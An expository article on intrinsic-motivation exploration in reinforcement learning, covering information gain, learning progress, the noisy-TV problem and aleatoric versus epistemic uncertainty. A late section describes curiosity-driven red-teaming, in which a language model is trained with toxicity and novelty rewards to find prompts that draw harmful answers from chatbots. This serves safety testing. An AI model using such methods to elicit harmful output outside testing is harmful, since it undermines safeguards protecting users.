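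## Rewarding what is learned: information gain and learning progress

An agent can also receive its bonus for learning, so that it does not first have to separate noise from surprise. *Information gain* measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works, and *learning progress* measures how much its predictions improve. The agent soon stops getting either from a screen of static, although each frame remains as surprising as the last.

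### Why known chance cancels

Suppose the agent has a list of possible worlds and gives each a probability. Let $W$ be the true world and $O$ the next observation. The expected information gain is

$$I(W;O) = H(O) - \mathbb{E}_W\left[H(O \mid W)\right].$$

The first term is the entropy of the agent's forecast. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew which world it was in. Randomness that the agent already understands adds the same amount to both terms, so it cancels out. Shyam and colleagues calculate a bonus of this form for their ensemble, with each model representing one possible world.

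For a coin that the agent knows to be fair, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For an untried button wired to an unknown lamp, the forecast also has an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing the wiring would remove all uncertainty, so the gain is 1 bit. Pressing the button again gives no further gain because the first press revealed the wiring.

A coin of unknown bias lies in between. Suppose every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. The agent forecasts heads with probability 1/2, which again gives 1 bit. If it knew the bias $\theta$, the entropy of a toss would be $H(\theta)$, so the first toss has an expected gain of

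$$1 - \int_0^1 H(\theta)\,d\theta = 1 - \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

The second toss yields 0.20 bits. After many tosses, the variance of the agent's estimate is about $\theta(1-\theta)/n$, and the expected gain from one more toss is about $1/(2n)$ in natural units, or $0.72/n$ bits, which is 0.007 bits after 100 tosses. The first 100 tosses yield about 2.7 bits on average, and the next 9,900 yield about 3.3 more. With a surprisal bonus, 10,000 tosses of a fair coin would yield 10,000 bits.

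An unfamiliar source of noise can therefore distract the agent, but only for a while. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that bonuses based on information gain converge to zero once the agent is certain enough about how its environment behaves, leaving only the task reward.

The information gained must be about facts that stay true. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fair die. Seeing which face landed upwards gives the agent $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits of information, but the next throw makes the agent uncertain again. An agent rewarded for information about the current state of the world could therefore keep throwing the die forever. If the reward counts only information about how the die is weighted, it soon shrinks towards zero as the agent learns the weighting.

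### Ideal agents that seek knowledge

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, define an ideal agent whose only goal is information gain. It can start with any countable list of possible worlds, including every environment a computer program could generate. They show that this agent does not treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it could not escape. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

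Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, programmed small versions of this agent and two older ones. All three update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and plan in the same way. They differ only in their reward for an observation $e$, to which the agent's overall forecast $\xi$ had given probability $\xi(e)$:

| Agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Shannon | $-\log \xi(e)$, the surprisal |
| Square | $-\xi(e)$ |
| Kullback–Leibler | the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs |

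In a world without chance, the first two agents are also sensible explorers. Each possible world then predicts a single outcome with certainty, so an outcome can be surprising only because the agent does not know which world it is in. With chance, a low $\xi(e)$ may come from either this ignorance or the randomness of the world itself.

In the demonstration "Hooked on noise", Aslanides put a noisy tile next to the starting position in a 10 × 10 maze. At each step, the tile gave a random observation from a set so large that each one was less probable than anything else the agent expected to see. The Shannon and Square agents stayed to watch the tile and stopped exploring. The Kullback–Leibler agent ignored it and explored the maze normally. All three agents planned approximately but updated their beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, so better inference would not have made the Shannon and Square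 agents resume exploring.

The agents also differed when the same maze had no tile designed to trap them. One location gave a task reward with a probability of 75%, and the agents began with no knowledge of the layout. After 200 steps, the Kullback–Leibler agent had visited 98.8% of the maze on average, the Square agent 86.9% and the Shannon agent 72.7%. The random rewards may have held back the Square and Shannon agents, which seek surprise, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of those rewards.

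When the agents already knew the layout and had to learn only where the dispenser was, the Kullback–Leibler agent's coverage fell to 77.2%. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so all actions were equally good and it moved at random. Information gain makes an agent explore a place only if its hypotheses leave something about that place uncertain.

An agent can use information gain without adding it to the task reward. BayesExp, one design that Aslanides describes, normally pursues the task but explores for a while when the information it could expect to gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls over time. A television whose randomness the agent already understands would never trigger this exploration, however low the threshold.

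### Too many possible worlds

The ideal agent is impractical because it has to keep track of every hypothesis. In Aslanides' program, planning time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter note in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that even a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of tile has $2^{36}$ possible layouts, or about 69 billion.

Neural networks need an approximation of information gain. VIME, a 2016 method, represents the agent's beliefs as probability distributions over a network's weights and rewards the change in those distributions after each step. An ensemble is a cruder substitute, and *CIG* points out that an agent whose beliefs consist of $M$ equally likely models can learn at most $\log_2 M$ bits, which is enough to identify the right model. With five models the limit is 2.3 bits, and the agent might reach it after a single observation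 of a large image.

An agent that plans several steps ahead can also overestimate how much it will learn. Two tosses of the unknown coin yield 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.48 bits, but an agent that scores each toss separately, using its present beliefs, counts 0.28 twice. *CIG* changes the ensemble's bonus to raise the limit, and subtracts from each planned step whatever the earlier steps would already have revealed. In one maze without noise, the *CIG* agent completed about ten times as many episodes as an agent that used the same ensemble in the ordinary way. In another, an agent rewarded for reaching varied states did about twice as well as the *CIG* agent. The derivation also assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere, which is false near a television, although the method coped with one in its tests.

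### Schmidhuber's curious controller

Learning progress does not require a list of possible worlds, because the agent only has to detect that its predictions are improving. Schmidhuber's 1991 system has a world model, which predicts the environment's next response, and a *confidence network* $C$, which predicts how wrong the world model will be. Two further networks choose the actions and estimate their long-term value. At each step:

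1. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, or occasionally a random one.
2. The world model predicts the response and then trains on what actually happened.
3. The confidence network trains on the size of the world model's error.
4. The agent receives a bonus equal to the change in the confidence network's estimate for that situation, in addition to any task reward.

If $C_n$ is the expected error in a situation after $n$ visits, the bonus for a visit is $C_{n-1} - C_n$. It is positive when the expected error falls and negative when it rises. Over $n$ visits, everything between the first and last estimates cancels:

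$$(C_0 - C_1) + (C_1 - C_2) + \dots + (C_{n-1} - C_n) = C_0 - C_n.$$

The total bonus from a situation therefore cannot exceed the error the agent expected there at the start, provided the estimate does not change between visits. If the expected error for a wired button falls from 0.5 to 0, the total bonus is 0.5, however many presses it takes. A fair coin that the agent already forecasts as 0.5 produces an error of 0.5 on every toss, so the bonus is zero.

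Schmidhuber reports a test in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, whose responses were partly random and partly deterministic. The test measured the world model's error only on the deterministic responses, since it could not learn the random ones. This error fell up to ten times faster with the curious agent than with random search. The agent soon found the states where the model could still improve and concentrated on them, while random search spent much of its time elsewhere.

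The "up to" result is a best case, and random search is a weak baseline. The paper reports no comparison with the older prediction-error reward, so it is unclear how much of the agent's gain came from avoiding noise and how much from skipping what it had already learned.

### Learning progress monitoring

Hou and colleagues developed a version for large images, *learning progress monitoring*, and cite the finding by Ten and colleagues that people follow learning progress too. It uses two networks. The dynamics network predicts the next observation, and its error $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual images. The error network $g$ learns how large an error the dynamics network would have made before its latest update. The bonus for taking action $a$ after observation $o$ is

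$$r = g(o, a) - \varepsilon.$$

If the squared error in a corridor has halved since the last update, the bonus is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Because of the logarithm, halving a small error earns the same bonus as halving a large one. When the agent faces static, the error network learns the average error, the dynamics network cannot improve on that average, and the bonus fluctuates around zero.

In tests, the method lost little when noise was present. One test used a simulated three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states. In one noisy version, a wall showed random pixels. In another, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The method reached 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, the highest coverage in each case. Without noise it reached about 1,269, slightly fewer than the agent rewarded for temporal distance. Noise is unlikely to have helped it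 explore, so differences of this size are probably partly due to chance, even though each result is an average of ten runs.

Hou and colleagues also added photographs to three Atari games in which agents also received task rewards. The photographs reduced learning progress monitoring's score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and left it almost unchanged in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that had scored best in Space Invaders without the photographs scored zero when they were added. In Montezuma's Revenge without added noise, learning progress monitoring earned task reward within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least twice as many.

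### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues describe their reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which suggests that more reward always means more information. Their theorem proves less than that. It concerns an idealised reward $r$: the average log error over all the settings the agent considered possible before it saw the data, minus the log error of the setting that fits the data best. If $IG$ is the information that the data provide about the correct setting, then

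$$r \ge \frac{1}{c}\,IG,$$

where $c$ is a positive constant, equal to half the number of observations in the standard case. The theorem also proves that $r$ is zero when $IG$ is zero and, as long as different settings give different errors, only then.

This gives a lower bound on the reward, and the reward and the gain agree at zero. Informative data therefore earn a reward, but the bound doesn't limit how large the reward can be for data with little information. If $c = 1$, for example, one dataset could have a reward of 5 and a gain of 1, and another a reward of 4 and a gain of 3. An agent that maximised the reward would choose the less informative dataset.

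The derivation also assumes Gaussian noise of equal strength everywhere. The noisy-TV problem arises because one place is much noisier than the others, so the theorem does not cover the case the method is designed to handle. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say how much of the result holds without this assumption, and they rely on their experiments instead.

They use a second theorem to argue that the error network is necessary. An agent could instead keep its previous dynamics network and compare its error with the new network's, but they argue that the difference can be negative even when the agent has gained information. Their counterexample requires an earlier setting that fits the data better than the new one, which is impossible if the new setting is the best possible fit, as they choose in practice. An imperfectly trained network could still produce the problem.

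### False progress and forgetting

Measuring progress on the wrong data can recreate the noisy-TV problem. Suppose a model forecasts 0.5 for a fair coin, the coin lands heads, and training moves the forecast 1% of the way towards 1. The squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.245, although the model has learned nothing about the next toss. An agent that measured its error on the same outcome before and after training would receive a bonus of 0.005 on every toss for ever. Hou and colleagues avoid this by measuring the current error on each new observation before the network trains on it.

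When an agent measures its progress on new observations, random variation in the errors averages out, but it can hide slow progress. If the noise is Gaussian with a variance of 1 and learning has reduced the expected squared error by 0.01, the agent would need to compare two averages of about 40,000 squared errors each before the improvement was as large as the typical difference due to chance. Progress is easier to detect on static with thousands of independent pixels, because the variation largely averages out within a single frame. Random photographs make it harder, since the error may depend heavily on whether the picture is bright or dark.

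Slow progress can be a problem even without noise. A rule that takes thousands of examples to learn yields no bonus until the agent's predictions start to improve, and the agent may leave before then. Schmidhuber wanted something like this so that the system would take on easy tasks before hard ones, but a learnable process can then look like noise for a long time.

Forgetting can let an agent earn rewards for learning the same thing repeatedly. Neural networks often get worse at old tasks while they train on new ones. Suppose the error in one room falls from 1 to 0.2 during a visit, then climbs back to 1 while the agent learns about another room. In Schmidhuber's design, a confidence network that still predicted an error of 0.2 would produce a bonus of −0.8 when the agent returned, which would cancel the reward for learning the room again. If the confidence network has also forgotten, nothing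 cancels that reward, and the agent can go back and forth between the two rooms forever.

Learning progress monitoring seems only partly protected. Its dynamics network trains on a store of past experience, which should limit forgetting, but its error network trains only on recent errors (the latest 100 in the maze), so it has little data on places the agent has not visited recently or at all. If it predicts too low an error in a new place, the first bonus there is negative. In Montezuma's Revenge, though, the bonus rose sharply when the agent entered a new region.

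Hou and colleagues estimate that the method's two networks need about as much computation as an aleatoric mapping agent and considerably less than an ensemble.

### What the alarm machine reveals

Each reward so far assumes its own definition of good exploration. Viteri and colleagues wanted a standard that did not depend on any particular reward. By their definition, one policy explores at least as well as another if, given enough time, someone could use its record of actions and observations to generate a record that looks, to any desired accuracy, like one from the other policy. This has to work in every possible world, without the person knowing which world is the true one.

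Their alarm machine shows how the comparison works. The agent chooses between inspecting, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and playing, which keeps the display on. It can hear the alarm either way. After the first step, the agent's choice of button determines the digit on the display, and only the colour is random. Someone with an inspector's record can therefore imitate everything a player would have seen by copying the alarm signals, using the known rule for the digits and tossing a coin for the colour.

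The reverse is impossible. After a million silent steps, the alarm may still be about to ring, or it may never ring. A person with only the player's record has to guess what inspection would have revealed, and in at least one possible world the guess is wrong at least half the time. If a policy inspects with probability $s$, its worst-case error is

$$\frac{1-s}{2},$$

which is zero only for a policy that always inspects. The main rewards lead to these choices:

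| Reward | Policies that maximise it |
|---|---|
| Surprisal | Play, at any discount factor below 1 |
| Count-based bonus | Play, over any run of at least 64 steps; all policies tie over an endless run |
| Empowerment | Play, at any discount factor below 1 and for the long-run average |
| Information gain | Inspect, at any discount factor below 1 and over any finite run; all policies tie over an endless run without discounting |

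Empowerment favours the display because the agent can control the digit, which is worth 1 bit whenever the display is active. Being able to control an uninformative screen can therefore keep an agent there, just as noise can.

### Where information gain ties, and where it wins

The tie arises because, without discounting, both choices yield 2 bits of information over an endless run. Viteri and colleagues suppose that the alarm never rings with probability 1/2, and that otherwise each possible delay is half as likely as the one before. The agent therefore starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the alarm. Inspection removes 1 bit at once, and the alarm signals remove the other over time. An agent that plays instead gains nothing from the first step and 0.81 bits from the first alarm signal, and later signals bring its total to 2 bits. Discounting gives earlier bits more weight, so information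 gain then favours inspection.

An agent that has heard nothing for long enough is almost certain that the alarm will never ring. Its remaining uncertainty, averaged over its prior beliefs, approaches zero. But at every moment there are still possible worlds in which the alarm has yet to ring, and in those worlds the agent is confidently wrong. A policy that never inspects can therefore maximise total information gain and still explore strictly worse than one that inspects.

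This cannot happen if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each a positive probability. Viteri and colleagues prove that, in this case, a policy that explores strictly better than another always has a higher total undiscounted information gain. If some policy explores at least as well as every other, the policies that do so are exactly those that maximise information gain. The proof relies on no world being too improbable. If the least likely world has a probability of 1/100, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.1 in any one world. The alarm machine has infinitely many possible delays with ever smaller probabilities, so no single limit applies to all of them.

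The result also depends on how the reward measures a change in beliefs. In another example there are four unknown bits, and so 16 equally likely worlds. One choice reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. If $q$ and $p$ are the agent's probabilities before and after an observation, the undiscounted totals are:

| Reward for a change in beliefs | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
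|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Brier, $\sum (p-q)^2$ | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute, $\sum \lvert p-q \rvert$ | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger, $\sum (\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2$ | 1.5 | 1.76 |

With the absolute or Hellinger reward, the agent prefers the choice that reveals less. These rewards add up the sizes of the changes in the agent's beliefs, and three small changes total more than one large one. Information gain and the Brier reward depend on average only on the agent's initial and final beliefs, so learning the same thing in several steps earns nothing extra. With any of the four rewards, the agent chooses inspection on the alarm machine at any discount factor below 1, so that test alone would not have revealed the difference.

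Sometimes no single policy is best. For example, if an agent can read only one of two unknown bits, it must give up learning the other. Viteri and colleagues construct a score that always ranks a strictly better explorer higher, even with infinitely many possible worlds, but it cannot remove this trade-off. They also prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score to arbitrary precision in every case.

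Viteri and colleagues tested simplified versions of the score on 22 small problems with four or eight possible worlds. In 18 problems, one version chose three-step policies that substituted for four-step experience better than the Brier reward's policies did. It tied in two and did worse in two. However, they designed the presentation and controls after looking at these cases, and an earlier benchmark with a criterion fixed in advance produced no wins over the Brier reward.

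## What counts as irreducible randomness

Methods that subtract noise or reward an agent for learning rely on distinguishing reducible from irreducible uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the distinction with a weather forecaster, who may be certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from very little data. More data could change the 20%, but not the 50%. The example assumes that the forecaster can get no other information about tomorrow's weather. With a better satellite, the 50% might become 90%.

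### Six hard cases

Suppose that two learners watch the same process. The *ideal learner* considers every rule that a computer could carry out and has unlimited time to calculate. The *limited learner* is a neural network of fixed size, with a fixed amount of computation for each prediction. This is how they would fare in six cases:

| Process | Ideal learner | Limited learner | What would remove the uncertainty |
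|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | Learns only the odds | Learns only the odds | Nothing, if the toss is physical chance |
| Pseudorandom generator with a short seed | Works out the seed, then predicts everything | Finds only noise | More computation, or the seed |
| Encrypted video | Works out the key and sees the film | Finds only static | Far more computation, or the key |
| Chaotic pendulum | Predicts until measurement errors have grown too large | Predicts for a shorter time at best | More precise measurement |
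| Process with a hidden cause | Learns only the odds | Learns only the odds | A view of the cause |
| Rule outside the limited learner's model class | Learns the rule | Keeps making the same errors | A richer model |

Even a coin toss is random only as an idealisation. A real coin obeys the laws of mechanics, and a machine that measured its speed and spin as it left the thumb could predict the outcome better than chance. Radioactive decay is a safer example of irreducible randomness, at least on the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics.

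A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short number, the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) discusses a seed of $n$ bits that produces a sequence of $2^n$ bits. If $n$ is 20, the sequence has about a million bits, and a learner that can't find the seed has a surprisal of 1 bit for each of them. An ideal learner that knows the generator can test each of the roughly one million seeds against the bits observed so far. After about 30 bits, usually only one seed still fits, and the learner can predict the rest of the sequence. Its total surprisal over the whole sequence is at most 20 bits.

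Testing every $n$-bit seed of a pseudorandom generator takes about $n2^n$ steps, so each extra bit roughly doubles the work. A computer that tests a million seeds a second would need about 18 minutes for a 30-bit seed and about 37,000 years for a 60-bit seed. If the generator is good, the sequences from the two seeds look equally random, so the computer can't tell from the output whether its search could finish in a reasonable time.

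Encryption deliberately relies on this difficulty. The standard cipher AES has at least $2^{128}$ possible keys. Only the right key would turn a long encrypted film into moving pictures, so the data contain enough information to identify it, but no existing computer could try every key. A viewer who has the key can therefore watch the film, while anyone else sees static in the same signal. Better methods can also reveal structure in data that previously looked random, without any new hardware. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, produced an improved attack on a weakened version of AES that scrambles the data fewer times.

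A chaotic pendulum, such as one with a second pendulum hanging from its end, is hard to predict mainly because of measurement error. Its laws of motion involve no chance, but small errors in the measured starting position grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold every two seconds and a camera measures the angles to within 0.001 radians, the error reaches about 1 radian after six seconds and the forecast is useless. A camera a thousand times more precise would add only another six seconds. An agent can therefore learn to predict the next frame, but the pendulum's position a minute ahead is effectively random to it.

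The television controlled by a dial in the next room has a hidden cause. Both learners are stuck if they can see only the screen, but not if they can walk next door. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on engineering risk, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. By that definition, the uncertainty changes from aleatory to epistemic when an agent discovers the door, even though the television hasn't changed.

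Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, apply the same argument to chatbots. The question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries. A chatbot can't remove the uncertainty using only the question, but it can by asking which country the user means.

Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a straight line fitted to curved data, where the true rule lies outside the model class. The best line through $y = x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1 is flat, at a height of 1/3, and its average squared error is 4/45, or about 0.09, no matter how many points the learner sees. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because more data would not remove it, while others call it epistemic because a model that could represent a curve would remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) separates *model uncertainty*,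 about which kind of model to use, from *approximation uncertainty*, about how close the learner has come to the best model of that kind. More data reduces only approximation uncertainty.

Earthquake forecasters face the same choice. According to *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, a simpler earthquake model has more aleatory and less epistemic uncertainty than a detailed one, because whatever the model leaves out counts as chance.

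Apart from physical chance, uncertainty is irreducible only for a particular learner, because that learner cannot observe the cause, represent the rule or carry out the computation.

### Random numbers from a clock

Some numbers used in cryptography looked random for decades before they turned out to follow a simple rule. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, which are equations used in digital signatures. Each was based on a 160-bit seed from the National Security Agency (NSA). According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA did not explain where the seeds came from. Cook's *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026) explains that cryptographers suspected that the NSA might have chosen them to create a secret weakness. The best lead came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, who recalled that the seeds came from scrambling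 a joke sentence.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found where the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from. They came from an ordinary pseudorandom generator seeded from the computer's clock. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that Claude took under 30 minutes and that the employee who posed the problem had not mentioned the joke-sentence theory.

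In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes confirming the result by programming the procedure himself. The seed for the curve P-256, for example, was the 1,842nd candidate the generator produced when started from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Such a match is almost certainly not a coincidence, because checking 10,000 candidates for every second of two years covers only about $6 \times 10^{11}$ of the more than $10^{48}$ possible 160-bit seeds.

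Each seed seemed to contain 160 bits of randomness to anyone who did not know the rule. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had been able to choose any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had barely 30 bits of choice, which is too few to create the kind of deliberate weakness that cryptographers had described.

Cook notes that the search took a lot of brute force and some cleverness about what to try. The cleverness mattered because people had been searching the wrong model class, and no joke sentence would have led them to the procedure. They also would not have known if they were getting closer, since a clock time off by one second does not produce a nearly correct seed. An agent rewarded for learning progress would have received almost no reward until it found the answer.

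The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the standard contains, and Valsorda has found no rule for which ones the NSA left out. A bug may be responsible, but for now the omissions look random.

### Dividing the entropy

Even when the learner and its possible models stay the same, the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to measure separately. The standard method rearranges the formula for expected information gain, with $O$ again as the next observation and $W$ as the true world:

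$$\underbrace{H(O)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(W;O)}_{\text{"epistemic"}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_W\left[H(O \mid W)\right]}_{\text{"aleatoric"}}.$$

The epistemic term, also called the *mutual information*, is the expected information gain itself, and the remainder is the agent's estimate of the randomness.

If a coin's bias is equally likely to take any value, the 1 bit of uncertainty about the next flip splits into 0.28 bits epistemic and 0.72 bits aleatoric. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) object that an agent with this prior knows nothing about the coin, so its epistemic uncertainty should be highest. If the agent instead knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, both equally likely, the epistemic term rises to 1 bit, although the agent has ruled out every other bias. They conclude that mutual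 information, the quantity used for the epistemic term, measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

This matters less for exploration, because a single toss settles whether a coin has two heads or two tails but reveals little about a coin that could have any bias, so the bonus should be larger for the first coin. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the numbers correctly measure information.

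The aleatoric term is more troublesome because its estimate depends on what the agent has yet to learn. Suppose the coin of unknown bias has two heads. Its tosses involve no chance, but the estimate starts at 0.72 bits because the agent averages over biases it has not yet ruled out. Li makes a similar point about wind loads on buildings in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. The wind may be random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past data, so their model of the randomness is also uncertain.

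Wimmer and colleagues found this problem in practice when they trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. They expected the aleatoric estimate to approach its true value from below, but in three of four combinations of dataset and method, it started high and fell as the data increased. An agent that subtracted such an estimate could avoid a place because it knew too little about it.

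They also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. If complete ignorance put total and epistemic uncertainty at the same maximum, aleatoric uncertainty would have to be zero, even for a fair coin. In their view, subtracting an ideal measure of epistemic uncertainty from the total would at best give a lower bound on the true randomness.

Kirchhof and colleagues cite further evidence that aleatoric and epistemic estimates are hard to tell apart. In a 2024 study by Mucsányi and others, the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The aleatoric estimate was also about as good as the epistemic one at detecting unfamiliar data, which is what the epistemic estimate is meant for. If the same were true for an exploring agent, the places with the highest epistemic estimates would also tend to be the noisiest. But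 the clearest example comes from an image classifier, which, unlike an agent with an ensemble, can't keep returning to a noisy source until its models agree about it.

### Can an imperfect estimate still guide exploration?

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose a more careful definition in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). Let $p_n$ be the learner's prediction after $n$ observations, and let $h$ measure how uncertain a prediction is. The reducible part is then

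$$h(p_n) - \mathbb{E}\left[h(p_\infty)\right],$$

where $p_\infty$ is the prediction that the learner would make after endless further data. Its size depends on how the learner's errors are scored, how it learns and which data it collects. An agent that never enters the room with the dial can therefore have less reducible uncertainty about the television than one that does.

An agent can't collect endless data, so it has to estimate this quantity. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that mutual information can be a very poor estimate, even in simple simulations where the learner would eventually discover the true process. Some earlier results suggest that treating all the uncertainty as reducible would have been more accurate.

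Yet mutual information works better in practice than this suggests. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that models made better predictions when their training examples were chosen by mutual information rather than total entropy, even though total entropy tended to be the better estimate of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear. They attribute this to mutual information more closely tracking how much can be learned about the model from the next observation, which matters more when a learner chooses its examples a few at a time. Kirchhof and colleagues, despite their criticisms, also accept that the distinction is useful for choosing which data to collect.

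An exploration bonus can work with inaccurate estimates, as long as it ranks informative options above noisy ones. But such a ranking is less reliable when learning is slow, because the value of the next observation is then a poor guide to what the agent could eventually learn.

### Giving up too soon or persisting too long

An agent can misjudge an unpredictable process by giving up on something it could have learned or by persisting with something it will never learn.

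An agent that gives up too soon loses whatever the knowledge would have been worth. It may also never discover the mistake, because it stops collecting the data that would reveal it. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that researchers can do the same, because once they label an uncertainty aleatoric, they may not try a richer model or another source of data. An agent also gives up this way when the models in its ensemble all settle on the same wrong prediction. This stops the robot from fixating on its bunch of keys, but it does harm if the task depends on how the keys move.

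An agent can limit the time and computation it wastes by deciding in advance how long to try to learn a process. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that the process follows a learnable rule, would need 500 steps to find out, and could learn 3 bits per step elsewhere. Trying means forgoing 1,500 bits, so it is worthwhile only if the rule is worth more than 15,000 bits. If the rule is worth 10,000 bits, the agent should move on, even though one time in ten it will give up on something it could have learned.

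The agent can reduce that risk by going back occasionally. If it doubles the gap between visits each time, it makes only about 20 visits in a million steps. But it gains little from returning unless its model, instruments or computing power has improved since its last visit.

Ideally, the agent would predict whether further effort will lead to more learning. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study when such predictions are possible. *Compression progress* is a form of learning progress that rewards the agent for finding a shorter description of what it has observed. The NIST seeds are a difficult case for any forecast based on past progress, because so little progress came before the answer.

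Compression progress can also reward an agent for persisting with something useless. Looks describes a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk in which an agent stores a long pseudorandom sequence and then gains access to the seed. With a 20-bit seed, the agent can replace about a million stored bits with 20 bits and a short program, and a longer seed would allow even greater compression. The agent receives an enormous reward for something most people would find very uninteresting. A machine that kept producing new sequences and then revealing their seeds could presumably hold the agent's attention indefinitely.

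If only the length of the description counted, an ideal learner would gain nothing from the seed, because a short program that searches for the seed would describe the sequence just as well. If computing time also counted, but only logarithmically, the gain for an $n$-bit seed would be about $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 4 bits for a 20-bit seed. The large reward arises for agents that lack the computing time to search, and compression progress is meant for such agents. Looks suggests giving these sequences no weight and giving more weight to things like books and human faces. The designer would then have to decide in advance what is worth learning, and part of the appeal of an exploration bonus is avoiding that decision.

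## Randomness-seeking in the training of language models

A language model trained with a bonus for novelty or uncertainty can write random text, so it doesn't need an outside source of randomness such as a noisy TV. It produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. When developers train it by reinforcement learning, the tokens are its actions and the text so far is its state. In a self-contained task such as a maths problem, the next state is the old text plus the chosen token, as *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out, so all the randomness comes from the model's own draws.

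Developers have seen bonuses make models far too random during training, and researchers have measured how strongly some methods of choosing training data favor noisy examples. There is little documented evidence of models drifting into gibberish in pursuit of novelty, though people fear it.

### Random text is always new

Suppose a model writes strings of ten words, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 2.5 billion possible pairs of neighbouring words. After 100,000 strings the model has used at most 900,000 of them, so the chance that a new random pair has appeared before is below 0.04%. A bonus for unused word combinations would stay close to its maximum for random strings but shrink over time for sensible sentences, which reuse common phrases.

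Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, used a bonus of this kind to test chatbots for harmful output. One language model writes test prompts, the chatbot answers, and a classifier scores how toxic the answer is. With that score as the only goal, the first model tends to find a few prompts that work and repeat them. Hong and colleagues therefore trained it on

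$$R(y) - \beta D_{KL} - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x),$$

where $R(y)$ is the toxicity score of the answer $y$. The second term penalises the model for moving away from ordinary language, as represented by a copy of the model from before this training. The third is an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the model for writing prompts $x$ to which it gave a low probability. The terms $B_i$ reward novelty relative to every earlier prompt, measured by shared word sequences in one case and by similarity of meaning in the other.

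When the chatbot's task was to follow instructions, the researchers also subtracted from the reward the probability, according to a second classifier, that the prompt was gibberish. They said the prompts should look as if a person had written them. An article from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, adds that the toxicity classifier can wrongly give nonsensical text a high score. Without this penalty, random text could therefore have earned both the novelty bonus and the task reward.

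That is a good reason for the penalty, but Hong and colleagues do not report that their model drifted into gibberish without it. They applied the same penalty to the methods they compared against, and found that all of them satisfied it easily. In a separate test without the penalty, in which the task was to continue film reviews, the model with novelty bonuses elicited about as many toxic answers as the models without them. However, the toxicity classifier that supplied the reward also scored the answers in that comparison, and such classifiers can misjudge even ordinary text. In a later test on another chatbot, a different classifier gave high toxicity scores to several polite remarks that a question made no sense.

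The weights also matter. Hong and colleagues set the entropy weight to 0.01 and found that raising it to 1 made prompts considerably less effective. They acknowledge that designers have to tune the novelty weights to stop novelty from dominating the objective.

### Paying a model to be unpredictable

When models are trained to reason, reinforcement learning tends to cause *entropy collapse*, in which a model concentrates its probabilities on a few familiar answers before it has found better ones. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probabilities out again, is also the simplest remedy. The bonus doesn't shrink with practice, because a model that picks its tokens at random is just as random after a million tries.

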